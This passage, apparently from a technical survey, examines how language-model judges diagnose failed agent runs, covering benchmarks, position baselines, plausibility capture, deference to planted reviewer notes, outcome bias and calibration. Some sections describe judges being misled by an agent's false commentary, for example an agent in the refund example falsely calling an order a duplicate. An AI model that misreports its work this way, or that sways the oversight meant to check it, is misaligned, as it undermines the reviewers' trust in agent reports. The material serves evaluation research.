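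The other often-quoted figure, that only 66 of 596 failures have a decisive step confirmed by replay, comes from a separate set of runs by Llama 3.1 8B. The 66 include 56 of 154 airline failures but only 10 of 442 retail failures. The other 530 failures had no step that made the goal unreachable, so their labels followed the give-up convention. The advantage of naming the last step came from that convention. When Naagarajan and Streif scored the rules on 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best rule was right 44% of the time and a random guess 43%.

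The share of failures with a confirmed step was 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom support and 8% for a coding agent. The coding agent's share depends on what counts as confirmed. The 8% counts runs where the known fix, applied afterwards, no longer made the tests pass. Counting every run where the fix no longer fitted the changed files would raise the share to 52%.

Judges score low on SILENT-Bench partly because they misunderstand how the labels are defined. GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 runs of six or more steps by the 70B agent, presumably because it was looking for the original mistake. Mistral Small 24B matched 41% of labels for the 8B airline agent and 5% for the 70B agent. With the give-up convention explained in its prompt, it matched 85% and 31%. It still scored below the last-step rule for both agents, but judging it by the raw scores would badly underestimate how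 well it could read a run.

### Which systems beat position on Who&When

On Who&When, the labels fall earlier. The average label is 37% of the way through a run for the automatically assembled systems and 46% for Magentic-One. Naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time on the assembled systems, and naming the last is right 12.1% of the time on Magentic-One. Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published results with these rules, and six were reliably better:

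| System | Runs | Step accuracy | Lift, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAFFLES | Assembled | 51.6% | +35.7 | +25 to +46 |
| AgenTracer-8B, given the task's answer | Assembled | 42.9% | +27.0 | +16 to +37 |
| CORRECT | Assembled | 38.1% | +22.2 | +12 to +33 |
| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | Assembled | 37.3% | +21.4 | +11 to +32 |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3% | +17.2 | +2 to +31 |
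| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 27.6% | +15.5 | +2 to +29 |

Judges clearly beat the position baseline only on the shorter, assembled runs. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures that its developers labelled by replaying runs and planting faults. The model's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs was 20.7%, which is not reliably above the baseline. The best results in the original Who&When paper were not reliably above it on either kind of run.

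The three rules are also easy to beat. Always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time on the assembled runs, slightly more than the original paper's best result of 25.4%. Against this rule, GPT-4o's lead in Naagarajan and Streif's own test shrinks from 14 points to 4, though the systems in the table still beat the rule. A team should check whether its own agent has similar patterns. If the refund agent almost always opens the policy at step 3, and the outdated policy causes 45% of its failures, a rule that always names step 3 is right 45% of the time, so a judge with 50% accuracy would add very little.

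### Are single labels to blame for low scores?

The most recent scores on Who&When are well above both GPT-4o and position. The best results that Zheng and colleagues obtained by simply prompting a model were these:

| Model | Assembled: agent | Assembled: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
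| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The top step accuracies, 52.4% and 39.3%, are each about 26 points higher than always guessing the best fixed position would score. But the percentages appear to come from test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 64% for the first and from 24% to 58% for the second, and the order of the models means little.

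Zheng and colleagues also argue that smaller models recognise the faulty step even when they don't name it. Seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters, prompted to name the faulty step, were right in at most 24% of the assembled runs, less often than the second-step rule. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations found the step in 37% to 48%. But the classifier was trained on Who&When labels, so it could also have learned where the labelled step usually falls, and the study has no baseline that predicts the step from position alone. Position alone is unlikely to explain a score of 48%, though it could explain much of a score of 37%.

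In and colleagues blame the low scores on Who&When's single accepted answer, not on the models. To support this, they ran each model three times on every MP-Bench log, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared the ranking with the experts' using nDCG over the first five steps. In the version that gives extra weight to steps everyone flagged, the results were:

| | Magentic-One logs | Assembled logs |
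| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Best mix of three models | 0.50 | 0.82 |

These results show that models and experts often suspect the same steps. They don't show that scoring against single labels caused the earlier low scores, because In and colleagues also changed the logs, the models, the number of attempts and the measure. Unlike exact-step accuracy, a ranking score gives partial credit. A fairer test would score the same answers twice, once against one label and once against all of them.

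The newer results on Who&When also count against this explanation. The benchmark still accepts only one step, yet accuracy has risen from 30% with GPT-4o in Naagarajan and Streif's test to about 50% on the assembled runs. Much of the original low accuracy must therefore have been due to weaker models, unless the newer ones saw the benchmark during training, which is possible because it has been public since 2025. Single labels probably do lower scores, especially on runs like the refund run, but nobody has measured by how much.

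MP-Bench's only baseline is a random order, which is a weak comparison. If experts flag early steps more often than late ones, a list that always starts with the early steps will beat a random order without using the content of the logs. As with single labels, a better baseline would rank step positions by how often experts flagged them in half of the logs, then score that ranking on the other half. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.31 and 0.79 comes from understanding the failures.

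### The right step for the wrong reason

In the refund run, a judge could correctly blame step 3 but give the wrong reason, that the agent misread 20% as 10%. The figure in the document was 10%. An engineer who believed the judge's explanation would try to improve the agent's reading and leave the old policy where it was.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) measured how common this is. Three configurations of open-weight judges read the runs of customer-service and coding agents one step at a time, flagged errors and explained them. Data scientists who could see the whole run then assessed 1,131 of these flags.

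| Assessment | Flags | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right place, sound explanation | 555 | 49% |
| Right place, poor explanation | 289 | 26% |
| Nothing wrong at that step | 287 | 25% |

Even when a judge found a real error, its explanation was inadequate about a third of the time. Pisupati and colleagues scored the strongest judge at about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning. More reasoning effort helped, as GPT-OSS-120B pointed to a real error in 84% of its flags at high effort, compared with 59% at low effort.

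These figures measure only precision, because the annotators didn't look for errors that every judge had missed. The judges also flagged any mistake or wasted step, whether or not it made the run fail. A diagnostic judge has the harder job of choosing which mistakes caused the failure, but it can see how the run ended, so its explanations could be more or less accurate than these judges' flags.

### Grading explanations with a second model

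Having people read every explanation is expensive, so researchers often ask another model to do it. For example, In and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare each model's reason and proposed action with a summary of the experts' and give a score from 1 to 10. Average scores ranged from 6.1 to 8.3.

The absolute scores depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations of the Magentic-One logs averaged between 7.3 and 8.8, depending on which model graded them and which wrote the summaries. The ranking of the six models under test hardly changed, so such scores can be used to choose between judges. But agreement among graders doesn't establish that an explanation scoring 8 is good, and the only check of the grader against human judgement by In et al. was manual inspection. A single score also combines several qualities, so a well-written explanation with the wrong mechanism could still score fairly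 well.

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, compared model graders with people, using explanations of software bugs instead of agent failures. Twelve people and three models each passed or failed 24 explanations on four criteria. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the agreement a grader would reach by passing everything.

| Criterion | People passed | Models passed | Agreement | Agreement if always passing |
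| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% | 78% |
| Gives a usable next step | 90% | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 90% | 58% | 58% |

The models were more lenient than people on every criterion, especially brevity and the causal chain, the criterion that matters most for a diagnosis. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that model graders are reliable on the first three criteria. That is hard to accept, because the last column shows that on average the models did no better than a grader that passes everything. Grok 4.1 Fast passed every explanation on the next-step criterion, and its 90% agreement with people was the highest of the three models. The models may still be able to recognise bad explanations, but the sample has too few of them to tell.

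The same study offers some evidence that the scores reflect how useful an explanation is. In the tests that combined three kinds of debugging information, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed bugs 89% of the time using its own explanations from the highest-scoring quarter, and 34% of the time using those from the lowest. Without any explanation, it succeeded 50% of the time. Easy bugs probably lead to both better explanations and better fixes, so the explanations may have helped less than the gap implies. Still, the result for the lowest quarter suggests that a bad explanation may be worse than none.

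### A matching rubric

A grader has less room for leniency when it answers narrow questions one at a time. Four are enough for most diagnoses:

| Check | Passes if | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same step | The named step is in the label, or within the labelled range | A program |
| Same mechanism | The explanation describes the same kind of error as the label | A person or a model |
| Evidence present | The quoted text appears at the cited step and supports the claim | A program for the quotation, a person or a model for the support |
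| Correction works | The correction uses only what the agent could have known, and the run succeeds with it and any other correction the label requires | Replay, or an expert if replay is impossible |

The diagnosis that the agent misread 20% as 10% passes the first check and fails the second. If it quotes the 10% in the calculation at step 7, the quotation is genuine but doesn't support a misreading, because the policy at step 3 also gives 10%. The proposed correction, rereading the document, would produce the same figure.

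A diagnosis that blames the outdated version and proposes opening the current one passes all four checks. The last check has to include the correction for step 5, or the refund would come to $40 and a correct diagnosis would fail. The team should record separately that this diagnosis found one of the two causes. It should also report the four pass rates without adding them up, because a judge that finds the right step but proposes useless corrections needs different work from one that does the reverse.

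If a model checks the explanations, the team should first test it on ones that experts have already marked. About half of these should be bad, so that a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts only about half the time. The bad ones should include some that identify the right step but the wrong mechanism, like the misread 20%.

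## Testing and reducing the pull of plausible stories

A fluent explanation can affect which cause the judge chooses. On the refund run, the judge could accept the agent's claim that the third late delivery was a duplicate entry. It could adopt a diagnosis someone has suggested, such as a ticket note that blames the old policy. Or it could settle on the old policy by itself after reading only to step 3, then interpret the later steps to fit.

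Knowing that the run failed also makes ordinary steps look like mistakes. At step 8, the agent issued the refund without a second check. An agent that had calculated the right amount would probably have done the same, and nobody would have called that reckless.

### The same answers with and without explanations

Plausibility capture occurs when a judge accepts a claim more readily because a coherent explanation comes with it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, published in October 2026, introduced the term and a benchmark called JUPE. The benchmark has 180 main questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. A model answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges then looked at each image, question and answer, and accepted or rejected the answer. They judged the same answers again with different explanations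 attached, so only the explanation changed.

| Text attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Generic text that would fit any question | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Plain justifications lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, but generic text did not, so the judges were responding to the support for the specific answer, not just to the presence of an explanation. Arguments written to be persuasive worked no better than plain ones. Even when judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing generic text.

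The effect was about 20 points for the eight open models, much larger than for most of the six proprietary ones. Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

JUPE tests visual questions, so applying its results to agent diagnosis is an inference. In both cases, the judge sees a claim, some text supporting it and evidence that could refute it. The effect could be smaller for agent diagnosis if a language model can check a log more easily than an image, or larger if the evidence against a diagnosis is hundreds of steps away. The judges in JUPE also ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, although the effect persisted when the researchers asked them to reason before answering.

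### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to accept

A judge can reject fewer wrong answers because it has become worse at recognising them, or because it has become readier to accept everything. Signal detection theory measures these separately:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

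Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. A higher d′ means that the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. For Gemma 3-12B, one of the judges, the calculation is:

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers rejected | 46.9%, z = −0.078 | 21.9%, z = −0.776 |
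| Right answers rejected | 28.6%, z = −0.565 | 10.7%, z = −1.243 |
| d′ | −0.078 + 0.565 = 0.49 | −0.776 + 1.243 = 0.47 |
| c | ½ × (−0.643) = −0.32 | ½ × (−2.019) = −1.01 |

Gemma's ability to tell right from wrong hardly changed, but it became much more likely to accept. The average over all 14 judges shows the same pattern. With plain justifications, c fell by 0.39, while d′ rose by 0.04 (95% interval −0.16 to +0.26).

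This barely shows in overall accuracy because a judge that accepts more answers makes more mistakes on the wrong ones and fewer on the right ones. Average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 54.4% with plain justifications, because it caught 29 wrong answers instead of 39 but accepted 69 right answers instead of 56.

A team should therefore report both error rates for a judge that reviews proposed diagnoses. If only c has moved, a stricter threshold may be enough. If d′ is close to zero, no threshold will help, and the judge needs better evidence or a better method. The direction of the errors also depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of 48 such runs were successes it had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B,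 71 of 78 were failures it had accepted.

### When someone suggests the answer

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested the expectation that a judge is harder to mislead when it can investigate for itself. The judges were four models that could run code, query databases and inspect the files an agent had left behind. They judged whether agents had completed tasks from five datasets, all with automatic checks of the true outcome. Each model judged every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then repeated this with one added sentence, which said that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

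This sentence overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that a database migration had copied all 200 rows, but still marked the run as failed. In most reversals by the two Claude judges (67% for one and 75% for the other), the judge likewise investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped searching early or invented support for the note. The Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they had taken more turns, though this may be because difficult runs take longer to check.

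Brown and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which kinds of error from a fixed list were present. The judge marked more errors when given a note stating that a certain kind of error was present than when given no note. A note with only a request to check for the error had much less effect. The task had no verified labels, so the experiment shows that the diagnoses changed but not how many became wrong. It still suggests that a shop with an earlier diagnosis to pass on should write "check which version of the policy the agent used" rather than "the agent used the old policy".

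The notes in the main experiment were unusually blunt, but even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run led the judge to abandon about one in ten correct verdicts. Suggestions can also help. In the cases where the judge's original verdict was wrong, the note was right, and the judge corrected itself 30% of the time, though only about a third of these corrections came from better investigation.

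### Reasons written after the answer

A judge can also choose an answer for one reason and then state a different reason. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) examined this with five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries with the same content, so there was no good reason to prefer either one. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software.

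In one condition, the judges gave a verdict and then saw the same summaries with the labels swapped. They changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, even though the qualities they praised in the second verdict had been just as visible during the first. Some of the changes may have come from being asked twice, because none of the study's five conditions repeated the question with the same labels.

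The explanations also changed when the verdict did not. How much they changed is unclear, because the reported distances between explanations are larger than the formula would normally give for two unrelated texts. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals. Tapwal and colleagues also found that assertive wording made judges favour a summary, which suggests that an agent's confident written reasoning can make a judge's verdict more favourable.

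### Knowing how the run ended

People show outcome bias when they judge a decision by how it turned out, and hindsight bias when they think the outcome was more predictable than it was. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated a classic experiment in which people rate a doctor's decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the stated risk of dying from the operation was 8% in the first case and 2% in the second.

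*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, October 2026) found a related effect in language models. The study used 256 invented workplace tasks, each with two tools. One tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, the agent chose the more reliable tool, which then failed by chance. A model read this run and wrote a lesson for next time. A new session of the same model received the lesson and the full record of both tools, then chose which tool to use next.

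Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading that lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Both groups had the information that the last run had failed, so the difference came from the lesson. In half of the tasks, a failure could mean a continuing fault, so switching tools could be reasonable. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those tasks and about 4 points in the others, where the record ruled out a continuing fault. It also varied by model, staying below 10 points for the five from Anthropic and OpenAI.

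Writing such a lesson is much like diagnosing a failed run, since both require the model to say what the agent should have done differently. Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions. Asking the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one neutral instruction for successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%, although it isn't clear which of those two differences helped.

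A diagnostic prompt can use both ideas by asking the judge whether each suspected step was reasonable at the time and letting it answer that no step was at fault. Step 3 of the refund run still counts as an error under this test because the search at step 2 had shown the agent two versions of the policy. The missing second check at step 8 counts as an error only if the shop's rules required one.

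### The paired-story test

A team can measure how strongly its own judge responds to plausible stories:

1. Collect failures whose cause is known, from planted faults or successful repairs in replay, and add successful runs of the same tasks.
2. For each failure, write one true and one false diagnosis with the same length, tone and number of genuine quotations. For the refund run, the true one could blame the outdated policy. The false one could say that the agent looked up the wrong customer at step 4 and therefore saw the wrong orders. Ask people who haven't read the log how convincing each one sounds, and rewrite any pair with unequal ratings.
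3. Show the judge each diagnosis separately, first as a bare claim and then, in a new session, with its explanation. Ask whether it names one of the causes, and calculate d′ and c for both versions.
4. Ask the judge for its own diagnosis of several versions of each log. Keep every action and tool result the same, and change only the agent's commentary. For the refund run, one version could omit the claim about a duplicate entry, another could reword it, and a third could replace it with a different false account.
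5. Give the judge the successful runs too. For some, say that the run succeeded, for others that it failed, and for the rest nothing. Count how often the judge blames a sound step in each group.

If c falls when the explanations appear, the judge is accepting diagnoses because they come with a story. Changing the commentary tests whether the judge believes the agent, which it may do even if it is strict with other people's diagnoses. Some answers will change for no reason, as GPT-6 Luna's did in ReplayRCA, so the team should also run the judge twice on an identical log and use how often its answers change as the baseline.

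Xu and Gao ran a version of the commentary test on 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. Each run had one planted error, and in all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning about the task to the later steps, GPT-4.1's step accuracy fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made almost no difference. Four judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored nearly 100% on the original runs but lost 31 to 99 points after the addition, because they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. The small losses of the judges that weren't fine-tuned are encouraging, but the paired-story test is harder because the text added here didn't argue for a false cause.

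The successful runs are essential for measuring false alarms. Mohammadi's judges had false-alarm rates on clean runs that ranged from 0% to 100%. A hundred failures may not be enough. If explanations turn 20 rejections of false diagnoses into acceptances and 10 acceptances into rejections, the net drop of 10 points in correct rejections could still be due to chance.

### Warnings and instructions

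The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to be careful, but the results are mixed. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that could see information about earlier evaluations. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced that information's influence, though the study tried them on only one combination of model and task. On JUPE, telling judges to accept answers conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average. Gemma 3-12B improved by 22.7 points, but InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers.

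Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned by the note | Wrong verdicts corrected by the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line saying that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Guidelines drawn from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that overturns unsupported "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

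The single line worked best, but the judge also lost more than half of the useful corrections. Brown and colleagues wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other kinds of suggestions. It is safer to withhold earlier diagnoses until the judge has recorded its own, and then have a person review the cases where they differ.

### Hiding the agent's commentary

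Hiding the agent's account from the judge prevents the account from misleading it, but may also remove evidence the judge needs. With the full log, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs in the ALFAgent benchmark. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning, accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. The benchmark's planted errors appear mainly in that reasoning. In one run, the agent writes that a book is ready to be placed before it has found the book.

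Withholding the agent's commentary would do less harm in the refund run, because the policy, the page number and the warning are all in the tool results. The judge could still find the errors at steps 3 and 5, but without the agent's reasoning at step 10 it couldn't tell whether the agent had dismissed the warning or overlooked it. As a compromise, the judge could diagnose the failure from the actions and tool results first, then read the commentary and explain any change to its diagnosis, though this still needs testing.

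### Requiring evidence first

It is easy to require quotations from a judge, and some of the checking is easy too. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic method in which a program looks up each quotation at the cited step and discards those that don't match. This catches invented evidence but not a genuine quotation that supports the wrong story. In Brown and colleagues' test, the evidence checklist prevented few of the reversals, which fits their finding that the Claude judges usually had the right evidence and deferred anyway.

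The order of the judge's steps seems to matter more. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes with quotations before giving any verdict, then score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing the notes. After the labels switched, these judges changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases. Part of this stability may come from caution, because without labels they called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie. A tie was the right answer in that test, but a diagnostic judge usually has to choose. Caution doesn't fully explain the stability, however, because judges that reasoned through four criteria without fixed notes also called most pairs a tie and still changed their verdict about 80% of the time.

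Structured reasoning without fixed notes also made the judge more sensitive to style. Differences in style moved the verdict by 8 to 14 points when the judge reasoned this way, 4 to 11 points when it gave a direct verdict, and at most 2 points when its notes were fixed. A team that wants the judge to reason before answering should therefore also prevent it from changing the evidence in its notes afterwards. For the refund run, the judge would list both policy versions, "page 1 of 2" and the warning about three deliveries in its notes before naming any cause.

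### Comparing rival causes

A team can make the judge compare several diagnoses instead of asking whether one is convincing. SIRCA lists candidate steps, has a model propose up to four hypothetical repairs, and scores them alone and in combination. It favours repairs that would solve the problem with few changes. On the automatically assembled runs in Who&When, it found the exact step 44.4% of the time, against about 32.5% for the best method Jiang and colleagues compared it with. It was less accurate on the longer Magentic-One runs. On 50 telecom runs that could have several causes, it found more of the labelled causes than simpler prompting did, but a smaller share of its answers were right (19.6% versus 23.2%).

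Comparing repairs is only one part of SIRCA, so these scores don't show how much the comparison contributes. A model also judges whether each repair would work, and that model can be as wrong about an imagined run as about the real one. The refund run is a favourable case because the judge can check by arithmetic that neither correction alone gives $60. A judge that has to do this calculation is unlikely to blame only the old policy.

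Comparing candidate causes can succeed only if the true cause is among them. In Qi and colleagues' analysis of their own method's misses, 40.1% came from the last stage, where the model had to choose among several plausible errors. The rest arose earlier, when the method failed to detect the critical error or wrongly dropped it from the list of candidates.

### Searching again

Judges also miss causes because they stop reading once they have a satisfactory answer. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a method called Continual Search. The judge makes a diagnosis, then has three more rounds in which it must challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it hasn't examined. In a control condition, the judge only has to reconsider and verify its answer.

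| Benchmark and judge | Median log, in tokens | First answer | Reconsidering | Continual Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MegaRCA-Mix, Claude Opus 4.8 | 286,000 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 | 286,000 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL, Claude Opus 4.8 | 100,000 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| Who&When (assembled), GPT-5.5 | 2,400 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |
| Who&When (assembled), Claude Opus 4.8 | 2,400 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

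The first three rows give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the last two give accuracy. On long logs, searching again helped both models, though GPT-5.5 gained just as much on MegaRCA-Mix from reconsidering. That benchmark has only 50 runs, so the exact gains are uncertain. Searching again also corrected some diagnoses that wrongly blamed the agent. Opus 4.8 recognised only 5% of the cases in which the benchmark itself was defective on its first reading, but 50% after one more round, without any false alarms.

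On short logs, the judge had already read nearly everything, and pressing it to look further made it abandon correct answers. The refund run has only twelve steps, so a judge should read it once, carefully. On a run of several hundred steps, further rounds are probably worthwhile, as long as the judge is prompted to look for evidence it hasn't read and not just to reconsider its answer.

Taking more votes was a poor substitute. On TRAIL, Raj and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 four times independently and used the majority answer. The score fell from 0.482 to 0.430, at nearly twice the cost of Continual Search. A panel of four models scored 0.431.

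### Checking by intervention

If a team can restore the environment, replaying the run is a stronger check than any further reading, because the result doesn't depend on how well the diagnosis is written.

A much smaller intervention can sometimes settle a question. For example, opening page 2 of the order list is safe even in the live shop, and it would show that the third late delivery was a separate $100 order, not a duplicate. A program should record the page's contents and compare them with the agent's claim, because Brown and colleagues' judges sometimes confirmed a fact and then gave a verdict that contradicted it.

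## Putting a probability on each candidate cause

A diagnosis can remain uncertain after all these precautions. If each candidate cause came with a reliable probability, the shop could archive the old policy immediately when the judge gave it a 95% probability of being the cause, and have an engineer read the run when the judge gave it only 55%. Any model will produce a probability when asked, but it is hard to get one that matches how often the judge is right, which depends on what counts as a correct diagnosis.

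### What the probability refers to

"70% for step 3" could be the chance that one expert would name step 3, that most of a panel would name it, or that correcting step 3 would make the run succeed. Suppose that two thirds of experts, if they had to name one step of the refund run, would name step 3 and the rest step 5. Suppose also, as in the replay example, that the agent would open the second page of orders by itself in one continuation out of five. The correct probabilities then differ widely:

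| What the probability refers to | Step 3 | Step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One expert names this step | 67% | 33% |
| Most of a panel of three name this step | 74% | 26% |
| Correcting only this step makes the run succeed | 20% | 0% |

The first two rows each add up to 100% because an expert or a panel names exactly one step. The repair row doesn't, because the run needed both corrections.

Expert disagreement limits how confident a judge should be that it will match one expert. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators named the same step in 40.3% of pairs. On runs like those, even a judge that always picked the most popular step would match a randomly chosen annotator at most about 63% of the time (the square root of 0.403). The probability that a repair works has no such limit, but a team can check it only by replaying runs. A few continuations give only a rough estimate, so Shah reports every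 effect with a confidence interval. If a repair works in five continuations out of five, its true success rate could still be as low as 48%.

When a failure may have several causes, the judge should give a probability for each one and another for the combination. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the combined one only if the errors are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50% if they always succeed or fail together, and 0% if one always fails when the other succeeds.

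### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows whether a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For each group of diagnoses with similar confidence, it plots the share that were correct against the group's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the judge is calibrated and below it if the judge is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

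ECE = sum over all groups of (share of diagnoses in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a judge diagnoses 100 failed refund runs:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60 | 36 (60%) | 35 points |
| 65% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.23. A judge that stated 60% every time would have an ECE of zero on these runs, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which to review.

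The Brier score exposes that weakness. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A judge that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. A judge that states 90% for half of the runs and 30% for the other half, and is right at those rates, also has an ECE of zero but scores 0.15. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the diagnoses, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

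Small labelled sets also inflate the ECE. With ten groups and 184 runs, the size of Who&When, a perfectly calibrated judge whose confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone. Afrin and Shihab therefore rely mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure, log loss, and treat ECE as a secondary check.

### Scoring against a split panel

Suppose three annotators must each name one step of the refund run, and two choose step 3 while one chooses step 5. Two judges each divide their confidence among step 3, step 5 and "other". With several candidates, the Brier score sums the squared differences across all of them.

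| Judge's probabilities | Against the majority label (1, 0, 0) | Against the soft label (0.67, 0.33, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.005 | 0.161 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.016 |

Against the majority label, the nearly certain judge scores 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is almost perfect. The other judge came much closer to the actual split, yet its score is about 50 times worse. Scoring against a hard label thus rewards overconfidence when experts disagree, and a team that tunes its judge on such labels will make it report less uncertainty.

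Majority labels are the right choice if the judge should predict the majority. Over many similar runs, these labels would still penalise 95% confidence, because if experts are split two to one overall, about a quarter of three-person panels would favour step 5. If the judge should predict what a single expert would say, the team should use the soft label or average the judge's scores against each annotator. Both methods rank judges the same way.

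### Asking the judge for a number

The simplest method is to have the judge state its confidence along with its diagnosis. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which asks a judge to pick the correct answer from each of 350 pairs. GPT-4o was right about half the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.39. Two other measures of its confidence were no better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.47 for agreement across ten repeated attempts and 0.45 for the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right 77% of the time and had an ECE of 0.12.

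Stated confidence also tends to take the same few values. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnose failed Wi-Fi connections from packet captures, which record the messages devices exchange. The data covered 87 captures and 104 expert reviews. The model gave a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, whether easy or hard. Its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.57 for finding the cases that needed review, where 0.5 is chance.

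Making the judge consider alternatives helps. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list every plausible answer and spread 100% over the list, with "None of the above" covering everything else on open questions. For GPT-4.1, the ECE fell by about half or more:

| What the model had to state | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, open questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
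| One answer and its probability | 0.263 | 0.277 |
| Two answers and their probabilities | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| All plausible answers, adding up to 100% | 0.136 | 0.100 |

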